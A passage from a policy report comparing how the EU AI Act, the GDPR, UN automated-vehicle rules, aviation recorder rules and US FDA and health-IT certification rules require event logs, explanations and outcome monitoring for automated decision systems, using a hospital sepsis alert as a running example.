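Other systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company sells the first unit of its alert in July 2028, it can keep selling identical units to new hospitals without meeting the logging rules. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding old products but gives them a reason not to improve them. Epic's original sepsis model stayed in use for years after outside researchers found it inaccurate, and the exemption would encourage similar delays in Europe.

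The duties on medical devices may also be reduced before they start. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product safety laws already give equivalent protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be limited. Law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gives this deadline as 2 August 2028, but the official text sets that date for the new machinery rules.

### Event logs under Article 12

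Article 12 (full text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page) requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and to monitoring of the system by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use. The provider is the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, here the hospital.

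The article does not require a list of the variables that influenced each decision. Its general requirements do not mention input values, scores, thresholds or reasons. A log entry that read "03:00:02, calculation complete, call sent" might satisfy them, although it would not show that lactate led to the call.

On a stricter reading, if the provider knows that old lactate samples can mislead its model, the log should include the sample's age because it is plainly relevant to identifying a risk. The required fields would then depend on which hazards the provider has thought of. That is reasonable for known hazards but gives no protection against overlooked ones, for which investigators most need the data. Boeing, for example, underestimated the danger of an unintended MCAS activation before the Lion Air crash.

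Article 12 does contain a list of minimum fields, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those systems must record:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Trade summaries sometimes present the biometric logging fields as general duties. Compliance Kit's *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)* lists an activation time, a reference to the input database, the names of reviewers and the system's configuration as mandatory logs for high-risk AI. The first three resemble the biometric fields, and the fourth is not in Article 12 at all. A hospital that followed this list would look for a reference database that its alert does not have, and might not record the patient's heart rate.

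Even the biometric list covers input data only when a search finds a match, so a log with just the minimum fields would not help anyone investigate a case where the system failed to recognise a face.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the wording of the provider's duty, and Article 26 has a matching duty for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. But the provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the product goes on sale. A reviewer in the third year could therefore read how the alert was supposed to work but might find no log of what it did on a given night.

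### Draft standards for AI logs

Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 12 into requirements engineers can implement. The two relevant ones are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, and EN 18229-1, a European standard written for the AI Act. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, describes the drafts as they stood in December 2025.

Under the international draft, software writes log entries in three situations: during routine operation, when automatic monitoring finds something, and when a person intervenes. The entries record errors, their severity and context, and how the software handled them, including retries, fallbacks, notifications and escalation. They also include times, component identifiers and, where privacy allows, user identities. An annex gives a sample data structure, but the standard does not require a specific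 one.

The fields in VDE's summary would help the hospital show, for example, that a message to the team's pagers had failed. But they are better suited to software failures than to disputes about the software's decisions. At 02:00 in the running example, the alert used an old lactate value without any error, so a log built around error codes would show nothing unusual.

The European draft leaves the choice of events to the provider's risk management, which supports the stricter reading of Article 12. It also has separate provisions for biometric systems.

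Neither standard appears to be finished. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft, the last stage before publication. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the European standard as a draft, prEN 18229-1. A company that complies with a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. Until prEN 18229-1 is final and the EU has formally recognised it, a provider has to work out for itself what Article 12 requires.

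### Reasons under Articles 13, 14 and 86

Three articles of the AI Act deal with explanation, and they serve different people. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers*. The instructions must describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". A provider could therefore comply by supplying a good manual and a score whose meaning is clear, without explaining any individual decision.

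Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets the person overseeing it, such as the nurse, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly and override it. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output (Article 14, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is enough, because system design and working conditions also cause the bias. The experiments on explanations and clinicians support their doubt, since people who could see the model's reasons still accepted much of its bad advice.

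Article 86 comes closest to giving people a right to reasons for decisions that affect them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

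Patients at the hospital in the running example would probably not have this right, because the hospital's alert is high-risk as a medical device, not as an Annex III use. A patient whom triage software sent to the back of an emergency department queue might have it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the right also excludes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These exclusions make the right weakest for much of the software that can physically injure people.

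The right's starting date is also uncertain. Article 86 is in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, and a court may have to decide whether anyone can use the right before then.

The phrase "main elements" does not specify how much detail a person can expect. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. This is a sensible test because a patient told "Our system found you to be low priority" learns the software's role but has nothing to dispute. If the explanation says "your heart rate was recorded as 72", a patient whose pulse was 130 can object at once.

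### The Court of Justice on explaining automated decisions

The GDPR, the European data protection law, has its own right to an explanation. When a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, that person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025.

An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result. The court held that the agency had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would meet that requirement.

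The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the line on the nurse's screen about what would cancel the call. The court did not require Shapley values or any other method. Its suggestion avoids many disputes about attribution, but it lets the company choose which counterfactual to mention.

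The agency also claimed trade secret protection. The court ruled that a company cannot refuse disclosure outright on this ground. It must show the disputed information, which may include the model, to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides whether the customer can see it by weighing the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right.

The limit to solely automated decisions could exclude a hospital alert whether or not it calls the team. A nurse can cancel a call, so a call is arguably not solely automated. No one checks the decision when the alert makes no call, but a hospital could argue that the alert made no decision because staff could have called the team themselves. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score can count as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, but it has not settled the question for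 alerts. If the patient died, the GDPR no longer protects their data, so the family would need a right under national law.

### Following outcomes under Articles 26 and 72

The AI Act divides the duty to follow outcomes between the hospital and the alert's provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the hospital must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. It must report a serious incident immediately.

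The same article gives staff some protection by requiring a hospital to tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. That would be a natural time to agree on who can see the record of each nurse's overrides.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to follow a written monitoring plan. The EU originally intended to impose a standard template for the plan, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that each company can adapt the monitoring to its own organisation. This flexibility helps companies with unusual products but makes it harder to compare hospital alerts from different suppliers.

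These duties require someone to watch for harm but do not specify how to determine what caused it. Suppose a patient's heart stops 40 minutes after an alert system made no call. The hospital can report this as a serious incident only if someone connects the cardiac arrest to the missing call, which is unlikely when the log records only calls. The articles also do not require a comparison group, so a provider need not find out whether the calls made any difference.

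### Automated vehicles

Vehicle regulators have specified the contents of a log in much more detail. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted two rules for self-driving vehicles, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. The first suits countries where authorities approve a type of vehicle before sale. Countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States, can write the second into national law. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

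Every such vehicle needs a data storage system for automated driving. A guidance document from April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, describes two kinds of data:

| Data | When the vehicle records them | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Events with times | Whenever they happen | Switching automated driving on or off, leaving the conditions the system was designed for, fallback responses |
| Time series | Around a trigger such as a collision | Vehicle movement, sensor information, camera images |

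For a trigger such as a collision, the images must run from seven seconds before it to seven seconds after. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the working group made these images mandatory in April, after the draft had left that field of the table blank. The group had also agreed in February on a definition of "detected objects" for the recorder. An investigator could then compare the images with what the software detected. If a pedestrian is visible in the images but missing from the detected objects, the fault probably lies in perception, but if the software detected the pedestrian and drove on, the investigator should look at how it chose its path.

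The listed data are good evidence for working out the software's reasons, but they do not record those reasons. For example, they would not show why the software expected the pedestrian to stop at the kerb. To find out, an engineer would have to replay the inputs through the same software version, and a fourteen-second excerpt may not contain everything the software used.

The events can record alerts that occur before the images begin. The UK's transport department showed the working group a case from a US crash investigation in which the vehicle gave the driver a first alert lasting five seconds, a second lasting eight, and then a third. Images that begin seven seconds before a collision would miss the entire first alert in such a sequence. A timestamped event for each alert would record it and take up almost no storage space.

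A recorder that saves time series only after a collision gives investigators no data on near misses, such as when the car braked just in time, or when it should have braked and another driver swerved. The working group has begun to discuss near misses, but by March 2026 it had not agreed on what the term means or how much recording them would improve safety.

Industry's main recorded objection is to how often data must be recorded under a related set of rules, those for event data recorders. These are the crash recorders in ordinary cars, including cars with automatic emergency braking. The associations of carmakers and parts suppliers opposed raising the sampling rate for new data from 2 readings a second to 10 because of the burden of implementing it. Regulators wanted the higher rate for reconstructing accidents, and the group adopted it in March. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the two sides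 still disagreed in June about the rates for some data.

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 7 metres between readings at the lower rate and 1.4 metres at the higher one. If automatic braking starts one second before an impact, the lower rate gives two or three readings of the whole intervention, which may not be enough to tell whether the car or the driver braked first.

The amount of data is small in either case. A recorder that saves 50 four-byte signals 10 times a second for 14 seconds would produce 28 kilobytes. Four cameras that each save ten 100-kilobyte images a second over the same period would produce 56 megabytes, or 2,000 times as much. Data volume is therefore a reasonable objection to saving images, but not to recording signals more often. Redesigning and retesting components would probably be a greater burden, particularly if the memory has to survive a fire.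 The group was also still debating that requirement in February.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the rules require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems and to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road. Manufacturers must also show that the automated system drives at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules rely more on this evidence than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. That suits software that encounters situations test designers didn't foresee, provided regulators have the staff to review the evidence.

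### Aircraft

Aviation has the longest experience of mandatory recording. US rules require flight data recorders on large airliners built since August 2002 to capture 88 parameters, including the pilots' control inputs, the positions of the control surfaces, the autopilot's modes, warnings, and the angle of attack if the aircraft has a sensor for it. The recorder must keep at least the last 25 hours. Manufacturers often record far more than the minimum, as on Lion Air flight 610.

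Requirements for sound recording have been weaker, and US rules long required cockpit voice recorders to keep only two hours of audio. In January 2024, a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 shortly after take-off. The aircraft landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, so it recorded over the emergency. Later that year, Congress ordered a move to 25-hour recorders, which Europe already required on new large airliners. A retention period has to last until someone realises that the record matters, and the six-month minimum in the AI Act could also be too short.

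Certification rules also require cockpit alerts to give pilots the information they need to identify the abnormal condition and decide what to do. But this rule covers only alerts, so an automatic function such as MCAS could move the stabilizer without triggering an alert that named it. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. Disclosure to the FAA doesn't show pilots what the system is doing in flight, but it makes it harder to leave the system out of the manuals unnoticed.

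Aviation has a very strong duty to follow outcomes. Governments investigate accidents. In the EU, pilots, engineers and others must also report specified safety occurrences within 72 hours, and airlines with large aircraft must routinely analyse data from ordinary flights. Airlines therefore examine thousands of uneventful landings as well as the bad ones, much as a hospital might review the hours when no call was made.

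Aviation regulators are allowing machine learning cautiously. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes software that finishes learning before an aircraft flies from software that keeps learning in service, which is much harder to certify. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and in late 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Its earlier guidance asks designers to provide a way to record the data needed to explain an AI system's behaviour after a flight. This is closer to what an auditor needs than Article 12 is, because the explanation required determines which data are recorded.

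The AI Act applies to aviation only indirectly. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 12, into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI safety components, but it does not have to copy them.

### Medical software in the United States

Under US law, software that gives clinicians recommendations can avoid regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

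The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026, and time pressure now counts against a product under this criterion. A clinician who has to act at once may have no time to review the reasons, however clearly the screen lists them. The hospital's alert would probably fail because a nurse at 03:00 has about a minute to act. A program that suggests a cholesterol test at a routine appointment could pass.

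The FDA's approach fits the evidence on explanations and users, because a reason helps only someone who has time to check it. It also has the useful side effect of bringing products that count as devices under the rules on reporting harm. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days, and hospitals must report deaths within ten working days. Because the most urgent alerts count as devices, manufacturers and hospitals have a duty to follow their outcomes, although the FDA has no general rule that an alert must log the inputs to every decision.

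A different US rule required disclosure about the model as a whole. From January 2025, certified health records software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how its developer would maintain it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

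The US government has now dropped both requirements. ONC, the office in charge of certification, proposed this in December 2025 and made it final on 26 October 2026, in a rule called HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, and the final rule removes 14. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final rule as significantly scaled back, but the rule still removes the disclosure requirement. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027.

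Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation* reports that officials gave two reasons for dropping the disclosures: a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason deserves an answer, because a nurse on a night shift has no use for 31 facts about a model, and few doctors are likely to have looked them up.

But the disclosures could help whoever decides whether the hospital should buy the tool. Years before outside researchers measured the delay, a buyer who had known how Epic's first sepsis model defined sepsis could have suspected that its alerts would come late. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. A large hospital group may well get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

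### A duty to explain without the evidence

Most of these rules give someone a right to an explanation or require an organisation to keep a log, but they do not ensure that the log could support the explanation. Suppose a patient survived a cardiac arrest after the alert made no call at 02:00, and asks nine months later why nobody came. Suppose also that a court decides the hospital must explain the decision, though it might not. To answer as the Court of Justice suggested, the hospital has to say how different data would have changed the result, and for that it needs the patient's inputs at 02:00, the model version and the threshold.

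Article 12 may not have required the system to log the inputs. The six-month retention period is over, so the hospital may have deleted the log. If the provider hosts the model and has replaced it, the hospital can't rerun the inputs on the original. The hospital could still write a fluent explanation from the patient's notes and the manual, but this would be worse than admitting that it does not know. The notes contain the corrected laboratory results, not the ones the software had, so the explanation might sound confident and be wrong.

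Organisations often notice this too late. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by an adviser who prepares companies for the Act, reports that deployers tend to think providing the evidence is the vendor's job. The adviser would judge an organisation by whether it can show how it used, monitored and logged each system, rather than by how well its lawyers know Article 26. A hospital should therefore settle in its contract with the vendor who stores the inputs, who keeps old model versions and for how long.

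Liability law may do more to close the gap than the AI Act. A new EU directive on defective products treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer fails to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Injured people usually have three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, and can generally sue only within ten years of the sale. In many cases a manufacturer can legally delete its logs after six months, but it may then lack the evidence to defend itself against a later claim.

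A better rule would require an organisation to keep the inputs, policy version and output of a decision for as long as a person has a legal right to ask for an explanation of it. The organisation would not have to keep attributions, which a reviewer can calculate later, and engineers could choose the format.

### Whether these duties cost too much

Companies and governments in Europe and the United States argue that such rules are already too expensive. The Omnibus cites a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and a risk of significantly higher costs if the high-risk duties had started on time. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of HTI-5, presents removing requirements as a way to give developers more time for what hospitals need and to let new competitors into the market. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*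 (Pennic, 2026) puts the expected saving at $1.55 billion.

These claims are plausible, but they are little help in estimating the cost of decision records. The $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, including many criteria for older technology unrelated to AI, so it is not an estimate of the cost of the source attributes. The EU blames its unexpected burden on late standards and late national authorities. That justified a delay, because a company that builds a log before the standard exists may have to rebuild it, but it doesn't show that logs are a bad idea.

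Storing the record costs little, since ten years of hourly entries for a 500-bed hospital would fit on many phones. Most of the expense is in assessments, documentation and legal advice, which burden small companies most. The Omnibus reduces some of this expense by allowing small companies to use simpler forms. Longer retention also increases the privacy risk, since ten years of patient data can leak as easily as six months of it, and the hospital has more data to protect.

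Requiring systems to show reasons on the screen is harder to justify than requiring them to keep records. Experiments have not shown that explanations reliably help people reject bad advice, so a law that required a detailed explanation with every alert could take up nurses' attention for little benefit. Keeping a record takes almost none of their attention, and outside researchers could expose the faults in Epic's model because a hospital had saved the model's scores. If lawmakers want to reduce the burden, they should cut paperwork that nobody reads before they cut records of the inputs and outputs of individual decisions.

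The table compares the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rules | Log events | Disclose reasons | Follow outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Events relevant to risk and monitoring, kept at least six months; fixed fields only for remote biometric identification | Output that deployers can interpret; explanations to affected people for most Annex III uses | Monitoring by provider and deployer, and reports of serious incidents |
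| GDPR and case C-203/22 | No specific log | Procedure and principles actually applied, for solely automated decisions | None |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | Timestamped events, and time series and images around a trigger | No explanation of individual decisions among the listed data | Continuous monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer |
| Aviation rules | 88 or more parameters on large US airliners, kept for 25 hours | Alerts that identify the condition; disclosure of automatic flight-path systems to the FAA | Accident investigation, occurrence reports and, in the EU, analysis of routine flights |
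| FDA rules on medical software | No general log of each decision | A reviewable basis, if the product is to avoid regulation as a device | Reports of deaths and serious injuries, for devices |
| US health records certification after HTI-5 | No log of each AI decision | 31 source attributes no longer required | AI risk management no longer required |
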